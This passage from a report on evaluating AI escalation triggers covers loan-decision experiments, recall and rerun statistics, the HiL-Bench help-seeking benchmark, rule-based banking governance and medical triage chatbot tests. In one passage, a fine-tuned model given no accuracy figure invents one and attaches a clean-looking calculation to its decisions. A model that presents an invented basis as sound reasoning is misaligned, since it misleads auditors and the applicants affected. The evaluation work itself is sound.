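The lender also has to find the relevant cases without relying on the trigger. If underwriters label only the applications the trigger escalated, they will never discover a miss, and recall will come out at 100%. It is less work to label all 1,255 escalated applications and a random tenth of the 8,745 automated ones, then count each miss found in that tenth as ten, than to label everything. Montreuil and colleagues use this kind of weighting, where each case counts as one divided by its chance of selection, to train a deferral system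 on incomplete records. The weighted estimate is right on average if every case had a known, nonzero chance of selection and that chance did not depend on the unseen answer.

The drawback is that the estimates vary more. With 15 misses in the pool, the underwriters would expect to find one or two. Finding one gives an estimated recall of 97%, and finding three gives 90%. In about a fifth of such audits, they would find none and report perfect recall.

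### Why reruns are not new cases

Running an old case again takes less work than finding a new one, but repeated runs don't count as separate cases. Suppose the lender has only 30 relevant applications, runs each of them ten times and sees no misses. Treating this as 300 cases gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, which is too low because the ten runs of each application share the same facts. A trigger that detects a gap in one applicant's employment will probably detect it every time.

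Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the same formula to argue for analysing results by item. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 runs carry about as much information as 55 separate applications and the bound is about 5.5%. If every run of an application gives the same result, the 300 runs carry only as much information as 30 applications and the bound is almost 10%.

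The same applies to near-copies, such as one application submitted under twenty names. Miller found that accounting for grouping tripled the standard error on real data from a reading test with many questions about each passage. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for grouping by resampling whole groups instead of single answers.

Besides measuring flips, reruns average out the model's own randomness. In Miller's worked example, with yes-or-no scores and evenly spread difficulty, running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. More reruns can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the tester happened to choose.

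### Where reference labels come from

So far the lender has known which 300 applications needed an underwriter. In practice somebody has to label them, and small labelling errors can greatly change the measured recall. Suppose the labellers find all 300 but also wrongly mark 2% of the routine applications, which adds 194. The trigger escalates only about 19 of these and correctly treats the rest as routine, but the rest are counted as misses. Its measured recall is then 304 out of 494, or 62%, though its true recall is still 95%. Rechecking the apparent misses would help, but correcting errors only among the misses can only raise the measured recall, so some of the apparent catches need rechecking too.

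Independent review is a common way to label cases. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model and a human label each conversation separately. If they agree, their label is final. If they disagree, another reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the model's reasoning. This saves expert time, but nobody catches an error that the first two share, and the model's reasoning may sway the final reviewer.

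Experts sometimes disagree too much to give a case a fixed label. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that on several measures a correction fitted to one group of human annotators would not carry over to another, because "the human target itself moves". If two underwriters would send different files for review, a trigger can't match both, so the tester should report how often the underwriters agree alongside the trigger's recall.

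Past decisions, like the loan labels in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, are cheaper and plentiful, but scoring against them penalizes a model for correcting an old mistake or prejudice. The researchers also sampled 10,000 accepted and 10,000 rejected applications. This even split is a form of enrichment, so overall accuracy on the sample may differ from accuracy on applications as they arrive.

Outcomes are known for only some cases, though they seem more objective because a loan is either repaid or not. A lender sees repayment only for the applicants it accepted, and an employer sees job performance only for those it hired. This is the selective-labels problem. Suppose the lender approved 120 of its 300 relevant applications in the past and refused the other 180. The trigger misses 2 of the approved applications and 13 of the refused ones. A test based on repayment can use only the approved applications,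 so it gives a recall of 98% and doesn't detect the 13 misses among the refused ones.

Reweighting can't repair this if the lender always refused certain applicants, because they had no chance of appearing in the data. It can also go wrong for applicants the lender sometimes accepted. For example, an underwriter may have approved a few people with poor credit after a phone call that wasn't recorded in the file, and those people may repay more often than others whose files look the same. A lender could learn more by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some of those loans would go bad. It could also ask underwriters to reread the refused files, but that brings back the problem of expert disagreement.

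### A worked metric: HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents ask for help when they need it. Its 300 tasks involve writing software and querying databases, not lending, triage or hiring. The agent asks a human for a missing fact and then carries on, instead of handing over the whole decision. Still, it is a useful example of how to score both unnecessary escalations and missed ones.

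Annotators took tasks that leading models could usually solve and added three to five "blockers" to each. A blocker is a piece of information that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, the agent might have to query a database for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor race without being told what counts as quick. The agent can ask questions of a simulated human, played by another language model. If a question targets a blocker, the agent gets the information it needs. Otherwise, it gets the reply "irrelevant question".

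The score, Ask-F1, combines two proportions:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. If an agent asks 50 questions in a task with five blockers and resolves four of them, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, while the agent's Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

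To guard against lucky guesses, the designers also kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model solved it nearly 90% of the time with all the information supplied. Most blockers appear only once the agent starts work. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task but not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A screening test that shows a model only the opening description of a case could therefore underestimate how often the model would detect a gap later.

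With full information, the four models in the main experiment solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, the best one solved 39% of the database tasks, and the best result on software tasks was 9%. The table combines results for both types of task and includes GPT-5.5, a newer model that Trinh and colleagues added to their full leaderboard.

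| Model | Tasks solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest precision in this table and the lowest recall, meaning that it rarely asked questions but the ones it asked were good. Developers have released stronger models since, so the ranking matters less than the pattern of high precision with low recall.

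The differences between models are also less certain than they look. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gives a margin of about 5 points either way for the share of tasks solved. Even with 300 tasks, it ranks four models scoring between 20% and 28% as tied for first.

The system around the model can matter more than such gaps. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding tools and rewrote the instructions about asking. The share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

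A lender could calculate the same score for its trigger, but shouldn't use it as the pass mark. With 95% recall and 23% precision, the trigger scores 37%. Another trigger that escalated 300 applications, 110 of them relevant, would also score 37%, but it would miss 190 relevant cases instead of 15. The formula weights precision and recall equally, whereas the lender should base the weights on the costs of errors and reviews. HiL-Bench also puts blockers in every task, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would interrupt people over work that needs no help, as is true of 97% of the applications in the lender's pool.

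### Fixing the pass mark before the test

A trigger with 95% recall and 23% precision can look like a success or a failure, depending on which figure the lender emphasizes after seeing both. The lender should therefore write down what counts as a pass before anyone runs the test.

This matters more when a vendor can repeat the test. A trigger with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of handling 300 relevant cases without a miss. If the vendor makes a cosmetic change after each failure and tries again on 300 new cases, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40%. Testing many versions or many groups of applicants creates the same problem. *evalci* includes a correction that covers every pairwise comparison between models, so that a user can't apply it only to the favourable ones.

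Choosing the threshold on the test cases, as in the farmland study by Fumera and colleagues, also makes the result look better than it is. *LLM Performance Predictors* avoids this by choosing the threshold with the lowest cost, then applying it unchanged to separate test data.

The lender's written standard might allow one miss in 475 relevant applications, a flip rate of at most 2% among those applications, and an escalation rate of at most 13%, if that is all its underwriters can handle. The standard should name the people who will label the files and explain how they will settle disagreements, since a tester could otherwise turn a miss into a routine case by changing its label. If the trigger misses two applications, it has failed, and the lender can't decide afterwards that two misses were acceptable. It can repair the trigger and test it again on new applications, as long as it records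 every attempt.

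## Experiments on recorded loan decisions

Lenders keep records of thousands of applications they have already approved or refused. A tester can hide those decisions, give the applications to a language model and see which ones it escalates, without putting any applicant at risk. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this with applications to LendingClub, an online marketplace for consumer loans. To test whether models behave the same way in other work, they also had them predict whether hotel guests would cancel, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. They used a fifth dataset, of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, as a secondary check.

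### Two questions about each applicant

Each model predicted whether the lender had approved an applicant, then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate. The accuracy stated in the prompt, such as the 91% approval rate for applicants with credit scores above 700, came from a decision tree, a simple statistical model that sorts cases by one feature at a time. Each condition had 250 cases, or 50 when the model reasoned at length before answering. An escalation rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 250 cases and about 7 with 50.

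Stating the accuracy puts the models on equal terms because they are all given the same figure, such as 91%. But that figure describes a group of applicants, some of whom are harder to judge than others. If an applicant has a score of 712 but spends 60% of their income on debt payments, a model may have good reason to escalate the file. The scoring would still count this as over-escalation. That may be why some models' escalation rates rose and fell erratically as the stated accuracy increased, though DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju think noise could also explain it.

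### How readily each model escalates

The researchers plotted each model's escalation rate against the stated accuracy and fitted a straight line. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which that line crosses a 50% escalation rate. The last column below converts each threshold into the cost ratio, R, that would justify it, using the rule that the threshold should equal 1 − 1/R.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
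|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model escalates less readily than the smaller one. A lender that switched from Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.5-397B expecting only better predictions would also get a different escalation policy. On loans with a stated accuracy of 70%, the smaller Qwen model would decide most cases itself, while the larger one would escalate most.

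These thresholds are less precise than they look. The two highest come from extending a straight line beyond the range of any possible data, and a straight line fits an erratic curve badly. Each threshold also pools several kinds of work, so none is specific to loans. GPT-5-mini's excludes the films because of content filter restrictions. The gap between 53% and 91% is probably real, but the one between 81% and 85% may not be.

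### Inferring confidence from behaviour

The researchers then removed the stated accuracy to estimate each model's confidence in its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalates 30% of cases both when the prompt states an accuracy of 85% and when it gives no figure, they infer that the model's confidence is 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of 304 combinations of a model and a group of cases. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence ranged from 2 percentage points too low to 41 too high. As described earlier, GPT-5-mini's errors ran in opposite directions on some loans and some Wikipedia comments and nearly cancelled out.

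A model's confidence did not predict how cautious it was. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest inferred confidence, at 97%, but also one of the two highest thresholds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that a deployer has to measure both confidence and threshold.

The analysis assumes that a model escalates because it doubts its prediction, which is a weak point. On the self-driving dilemmas, Llama 3.3 70B escalated 97.7% of cases with a stated accuracy and 99.9% without one, even though it predicted people's choices correctly about 70% of the time. It presumably escalated because of the subject. Something similar could have happened with loans. If the researchers compared every dataset with one pooled curve, a model that treats loans as more serious than Wikipedia comments would look underconfident about loans and overconfident about comments, as GPT-5-mini does.

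Small sampling errors can also cause large errors in the inferred confidence. Suppose a model's escalation rate falls only from 60% to 50% as the stated accuracy rises from 60% to 100%. Each percentage point of escalation corresponds to four points of confidence, so a 3-point sampling error in the escalation rate shifts the confidence estimate by 12 points. A lender can avoid this problem by counting the wrong decisions that the model would have acted on, which requires no theory about what the model believes.

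### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Earlier sections described what happened when the prompt said that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation. The researchers also let the models reason for longer, with and without that statement in the prompt. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating, given R = 4 and a threshold of 75%.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
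|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost sentence | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone improved Qwen3.5-9B's predictions but not its choices, because the model also escalated less and so acted on too many doubtful cases. With both changes, the model knows the penalty for a mistake and can reason about whether acting is worth the risk.

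Even the best result, 87.1%, leaves about one choice in eight wrong. The score counts a needless referral the same as a bad decision that nobody reviews, so a lender can't tell from it which kind of mistake remains.

The researchers got much better results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, which means training it on additional examples. Each example showed how to copy the stated accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The examples covered loans, hotel bookings and Wikipedia comments, with cost ratios from 2 to 50. The fine-tuned model chose correctly almost 100% of the time, including on films, which were not in the fine-tuning examples. The paper attributes the remaining errors to a case where acting and escalating had the same cost, so neither choice was worse.

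### When nobody supplies the percentage

The fine-tuned model had learned to do a calculation using an accuracy figure it was given. When the researchers left the figure out, the model's share of correct choices dropped to 84.0% on loans and 84.7% on hotel bookings. It still wrote out the calculation, but with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

The average of 84% understates this problem. At R = 2 the threshold is 50%, so a model that always invents a figure between 75% and 85% always acts. At R = 8 or above, the threshold is at least 87.5%, so the same model always escalates. Either policy can be right most of the time without distinguishing between applicants. At R = 4, the threshold is 75%, at the edge of the invented range, and the model has to separate good bets from bad ones. It chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time there.

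This matters to any lender that can't state an accuracy for each application, perhaps because the loan product is new. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, the fine-tuned model would escalate nearly every application and save almost no work. If a mistake costs four times as much, the model would decide nearly every application itself and attach a calculation in which an auditor would find no arithmetic errors.

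A lender with enough history could work out the percentage from its own records, but it would have to keep accepted and rejected applications in their actual proportions. The experiment used equal numbers of each, whereas LendingClub rejected far more applications than it accepted. *P2P Loan acceptance and default prediction with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes over 16 million rejected applications and 1.6 million accepted ones between 2007 and 2017. Jagtiani (2019), discussing Eric Lam's *Funding Decisions in Online Marketplace Lending*, gives 28 million applications and 2 million loans for 2014 to 2018.

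The difference could make a stated accuracy badly misleading. Suppose that 91% of high-scoring applicants in an evenly split sample won approval, which is 91 approvals for every 9 refusals. If LendingClub really refused ten applications for each one it accepted, those 9 refusals would stand for 90. The true approval rate in the group would then be about 50%, so a model that relied on the 91% figure to predict approval would be wrong about half the time. For a group in which 91% of the sample were refused, the sample would instead understate the refusal rate, which would really be about 99%.

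Old records can also become a poor guide to new loans. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a conventional statistical model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on loans from 2018. The default rate was 19.7% in the training years, 23.1% in 2017 and 15.8% in 2018. Part of this variation may be an artefact, because the data include only loans that had been fully repaid or had defaulted, and many 2018 loans were presumably still outstanding. The model's raw probabilities were off by 29 percentage points on average. A correction fitted without the 2018 outcomes reduced this error to 6 points, which is still enough to put many loans on the wrong side of a threshold.

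### Approved is not the same as repaid

The loan experiment scored the models against LendingClub's past decisions, which included approvals of loans that later defaulted. Of the 1,345,310 loans in Tiwari's data, 268,559 (20%) ended in default. A language model that matched every one of those approvals would get a perfect score despite lending to all of the defaulters.

To match the lender's decisions, a model must also guess the lender's habits. In Lam's analysis of which applications LendingClub funded, with risk scores left out, the most important factor was how many years the applicant had been in work. A model could judge credit risk sensibly and still fail to guess how much that mattered. The model also has little information, since LendingClub's file on rejected applications has only 9 fields, compared with 150 for accepted loans. A test that includes both groups can use only the fields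 they share, so the task differs from that of an underwriter who reads bank statements and tax returns.

Scoring against repayment would be a harder test. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, Tiwari's model assigned the higher risk to the defaulter 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model would probably be less accurate at predicting repayment than at predicting approvals, so it would have to escalate more cases.

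Repayment is also unknown for everyone the lender refused. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) therefore calculates a range instead of a single figure. Suppose half of the accepted applicants of some type repaid. If the odds of repayment among similar refused applicants differ from theirs by at most a factor of two, then between a third and two-thirds of the refused applicants would have repaid. The tester has to choose that factor, because it can't be estimated from the records.

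Mansouri also shows which missing outcomes are most worth finding. In an experiment that hid known loan outcomes, recovering about 16% of them in order of usefulness removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the worst losses, compared with 16% when the same number were recovered at random. Refused applicants, though, may have no outcome to recover unless they borrowed the money elsewhere.

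### Letting the software measure its own uncertainty

A lender with no percentage to put in the prompt could use a score that the model itself produces. Sachan, Miller and Nguyen (2025) tried this in *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, using 8,400 short financial reports from small businesses seeking loans. They fine-tuned five models to recommend funding or rejection, and three experts reviewed 70 samples over three rounds of improvement. The best model, Llama 3 8B, had a precision of 81% and a recall of 82%.

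Sachan and colleagues propose accepting Llama 3's decision when entropy is below 0.164 and perplexity is below 47.824, and sending every other case to an expert. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, and perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model.

The paper gives neither the share of loans that fall below those cut-offs nor the error rate among those loans, so a lender can't tell whether the trigger works. The choice of scores is also doubtful. Perplexity concerns the wording, so a report in ordinary accounting language will have low perplexity even if the business is a borderline case. The entropy formula for a single case, −p log p, gives a low value when the probability p is near 0 as well as when it is near 1. With natural logarithms, a case falls below 0.164 if p is above about 82% or below about 6%. The paper also states that entropy runs from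 0 to 1 but reports an average of 1.1 for Llama 3.

The weakest model, BERT, had a correlation of −0.54 with the right answers, which also suggests that something went wrong in the experiment. A lender could have done better by reversing all of BERT's recommendations than by following those of Mistral 7B, which had a correlation of 0.41.

Asking the model to rate its own confidence is simpler. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that mortgage officers had put to a commercial chatbot, such as which deposits in a bank statement count as large. The benchmark has 188 test cases built on invented documents and covers newer models than the eight whose thresholds DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.8%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 80.7% and GPT-5.5 79.9%, on a scale that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. The leading models mostly erred by listing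 transactions that didn't belong.

Toles and colleagues then had each model rate every transaction in its list from 1 to 5 and kept only those rated 5. Gemini's score rose to 83.6%. The share of its lists with at least one wrong entry fell from 36.7% to 29.3%, while the share with an omission rose from zero to 3.3%. They had chosen the cut-off by trying different values on Gemini, so the other six models are a fairer test. Five of them improved, although GPT-5.5's gain of half a point could be chance, and DeepSeek's score fell to 77.8%. The ratings carry some information, but the experiment doesn't show how well they would work as an escalation trigger, because it discarded doubtful entries instead of sending them to a person.

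Toles and colleagues made two sets of documents for each question and answer, and found that Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second set wrong if it had got the first one wrong. They infer that most errors come from fixed false beliefs rather than chance. If so, a lender that runs each case twice and escalates it only when the answers differ could miss most errors.

The ratio alone doesn't show whether reruns would reveal errors. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly every time and guesses on the other 10%, getting half of those wrong. After an error on the first set, the chance of an error on the second is 50%. After a correct answer, it is about 2.6%, because most correct answers come from questions the model always gets right. The ratio is 19 even though every error was a random guess. To find out whether reruns would reveal errors, a lender has to rerun the same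 documents.

### Rules outside the model

Another option is to take some of the choices away from the model. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) compares the two approaches in work done at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. The researchers invented 300 banking cases. A fifth were credit approvals, and the rest included fraud alerts and sanctions checks. Each case has a risk score, a score for how complete the file is and a set of warning flags. Llama 3.1 70B had to approve, approve with conditions, decline, escalate or defer each case. A deferral also goes to a human reviewer, who needs to know what is missing.

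In the text-only version, the prompt contained the bank's policy and the model applied it. In the other version, software enforced fixed rules around the model. If a file was less than 15% complete, the software deferred it without calling the model. It escalated any case with an insider-dealing flag, and any transaction above $1 million with a risk score over 0.7. After the model answered, another rule overrode its decision if the file was less than 30% complete. The software also rejected thin explanations and had the model generate three candidate decisions before choosing one.

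Accuracy rose from 42% to 91%. The rules decided only 33% of the cases, so they can't explain all of that gain. Even if the model had got all of those cases wrong before and the rules got them all right, accuracy would have reached only 75%, so the model must also have done much better on the remaining cases. The researchers switched off parts of the system one at a time but did not report accuracy for those runs, so it is unclear which part helped. The correct answers also came from a formula based on the same risk scores, flags and completeness scores that the rules use, which gives the rules an advantage they wouldn't have with real underwriters' decisions.

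The study's most useful idea is to check whether a deferral gives the reviewer any information. In one that did not, the model wrote that the case needed further review because the situation was complex. A rule's message, by contrast, stated that the file was 11.2% complete, that the minimum was 15% and that more documents would resolve the problem, so an underwriter could act on it straight away.

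The researchers scored 27% of deferrals as empty in the text-only version and 7% in the version with rules, but they automatically gave a perfect score to every message written by a rule. About 41% of the deferrals that the model wrote itself were still empty. The 27% figure is also uncertain, because its margin of error suggests that the text-only model deferred only about ten of the 300 cases. The difference between 27% and 7% was not statistically significant (p = 0.162). The scoring checklist also rewards length and phrases such as "due to", so a wordy model could pass it without being helpful.

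When the researchers removed information from the files, accuracy fell to 39% with the rules and 33% without them, while the deferral messages under the rules stayed informative. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González take this as evidence that good governance does not always go with good accuracy. A simpler explanation is that they fixed the correct answers before removing the information. If a complete file deserved approval, the correct answer remained "approve" even after half of the file had been removed, so a system that sensibly deferred it lost a point. The rules might have scored much better if undecidable files had been labelled "refer", as Richardson and colleagues did in their insurance experiment.

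Fixed rules do have the clear advantage that a completeness score of 11.2% leads to the same result however the rest of the file is worded. In the text-only version, reversing the order of the fields and softening the language about risk changed the decision in 33% of cases, though the numbers stayed the same. With the rules in place, the same edits changed the decision in 26% of cases, all of which the model still decided.

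The rules helped less with cases near a cut-off. When the researchers moved many cases close to the cut-offs, accuracy with the rules was 64% and a quarter of the deferrals were empty. The reviewer would hardly notice the difference between a file that is 29% complete and one that is 31% complete, but only the first triggers the override.

### Noticing that a fact is missing

A bigger difficulty is that real files have no completeness score, so a person or a system has to notice that the grocery's floor area is missing before a rule can act on the gap. The stepwise system that Richardson and colleagues built included a step for finding such gaps, and it referred far more of the undecidable applications than a single prompt did.

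The researchers also ran every experiment on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-5.2. With the stepwise system, GPT-4o-mini reached an overall accuracy of 85.1%, compared with 77.6% for GPT-5.2 with a single prompt. A buyer who compares two vendors by the name of the model they use could easily pick the worse product. Giving the models passages from the rulebook without the additional steps slightly lowered accuracy for both.

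GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 70.1% with a single prompt to 78.0% with the stepwise system on applications that required combining facts, such as working out that half of a 12,000-square-foot shop exceeds a limit of 5,000. But on applications that openly broke one rule, accuracy fell slightly, from 84.3% to 81.9%, so the stepwise system got about 23 of 127 wrong. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of these it referred, which would each need a review, and how many it accepted, which could leave the insurer with a claim to pay.

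A fixed rule would do better on many of these plain violations. If an application form has a field for alcohol sales and the limit is 50% of revenue, ordinary software can compare the two numbers correctly every time. Richardson and colleagues likewise suggest using a language model to find the facts in untidy text and rules to apply known logic. The stepwise system took 4.7 seconds per application instead of 1.6, but the difference would rarely matter when the alternative is waiting for an underwriter.

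An agent that lacks information can also ask for it. Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, tested 13 models as assistants to an underwriter played by another language model. The simulated underwriter gave at most two facts at a time, so the assistant had to ask for the rest. The models got between 30% and 90% of the 300 tasks right. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to get a task right on every repeated attempt, success fell by as much as 20%.

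The benchmark also counts questions that the underwriter couldn't answer. GPT-5-nano asked about 1.5 of these per task and solved 47% of the tasks, while GPT-5-mini asked about 0.3 and solved 72%. GPT-5-nano also escalated far more readily than GPT-5-mini in the loan experiment. Asking a question isn't the same as handing over a decision, and GPT-5-nano may have understood the tasks less well. But a lender that chose GPT-5-nano for its high threshold, expecting a careful assistant, might find that it asks underwriters questions they can't answer.

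## Written test cases in medical triage

A lender can test software on old applications because the software reads much the same file as the underwriter did. Hospital records work less well for testing a chatbot that advises patients at home, since a nurse or doctor usually wrote them after examining the patient. Researchers therefore often write vignettes in which patients describe their symptoms, and decide beforehand how urgent each case is.

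These tests mostly measure how urgent the advice is, not whether a human takes over the decision. The two are hard to separate with a consumer chatbot because no nurse reads the conversation. A patient who follows the advice will see a clinician that day if sent to the emergency department, but may not see one for days if told to wait.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs.

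Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, added or left out an obstacle such as poor insurance, and added or left out someone else's opinion, such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: A (stay at home), B (see a doctor within weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians had independently labelled the vignettes using clinical guidelines, and their labels agreed closely. Half of the vignettes were "clear" cases with one correct level, and the other half were "edge" cases where two neighbouring levels were acceptable.

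On the clear cases, ChatGPT Health chose the correct level in 93% of responses at level B and 77% at level C, but in only 35% at level A (non-urgent) and 48% at level D (emergency). In 33 of the 64 responses to emergency cases (52%), it under-triaged the patient by advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged the patient in 83 of the 128 responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment.

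The 52% comes from four vignettes about two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in people who lack insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. As with the reruns discussed earlier, a tester learns much less from 16 variants of one text than from 16 different emergencies.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage any of them in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the miss rate to about one in six, but this would be no better an estimate for real patients, because the researchers chose the illnesses.

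These results suggest that ChatGPT Health recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is progressing. The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one explanation for the version with measurements, ChatGPT Health identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but gave it too little weight because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

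### The same vignettes with other models and formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They used one variant of each vignette, in which the patient was a white man with no obstacle to care and no outside opinion. In most formats, they ran each vignette twice per model.

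Under the original prompt, the chatbot had to rely only on the message, give a letter with a short explanation and a confidence percentage, and choose even if it would normally ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared this prompt with a rewrite in a patient's own style, to which the model could reply freely. In a third format, the model read the same rewrite but had to reply with a single letter. A physician checked that the rewrites kept the facts and the urgency, and the researchers replaced eight that did not. Two language models converted the free-text replies to letters.

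The table shows how many responses sent the patient to the emergency department. Where the two judges' totals differ, it gives both.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt, 16 variants | Six other models, original prompt | Six other models, free text | Six other models, single letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
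| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

Overall accuracy on the 60 vignettes varied much less between formats. The six models scored 82% with the original prompt, 79% in free text and 84% with a single letter. ChatGPT Health's answers to the same variants scored 80%. A buyer who saw only those figures would not know that the measured rate of missed emergencies could triple with the format.

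### How "be seen today" counted as a miss

None of the free-text replies to the emergency vignettes told the patient to wait for weeks or stay at home, and every judgement below level D was a C. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones (the acids involved) immediately and be seen that day, or to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. For asthma without measurements, they advised care within hours, at an urgent care centre or an emergency department.

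The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so a judge has to round advice to be seen today up or down. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. The judges therefore scored "Be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" as a C, which counted as under-triage because the reference label was D.

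Another reasonable scoring rule could give a different result. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with NHS 111 online, the symptom checker of England's public health service, on ten vignettes. When a system suggested several actions, Brown counted the most urgent one. Under that rule, the asthma advice that mentioned the emergency department would probably have passed.

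Brown's scoring also left out what happens after the software hands a case to a human. For a patient with acute glaucoma, which can quickly destroy sight, NHS 111 online arranged a call with a nurse. Brown recorded this as the test's only case of under-triage because the patient needed the emergency department immediately. But the software had escalated the case, and whether that was good enough depends on how soon the nurse calls and what the nurse decides. Brown recorded neither, because the scale had only two categories, "emergency department" and "not emergency department".

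The physicians also disagree about the right answer for the asthma patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had one physician review a small sample of free-text replies, including two to the symptom-only emergency vignettes, which the physician judged appropriate and safe. The physician doubted that a patient who can speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses must go to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose three physicians had labelled the case D, write that no experienced clinician would delay care for such patients. Without the disputed symptom-only asthma vignette, ChatGPT Health would still have missed 18 of 48 emergencies, and the six other models would have missed none of 36 with the original prompt.

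### How much the format explains

That comparison is the best evidence that the format alone did not cause ChatGPT Health's failures. The other models received the same instructions, and all of them sent the asthma patient to the emergency department when the case included measurements. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model that was also the least likely to escalate in the loan experiment, though choosing an urgency level is a different task. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) cites another test on the same benchmark, in which the medical assistant OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies.

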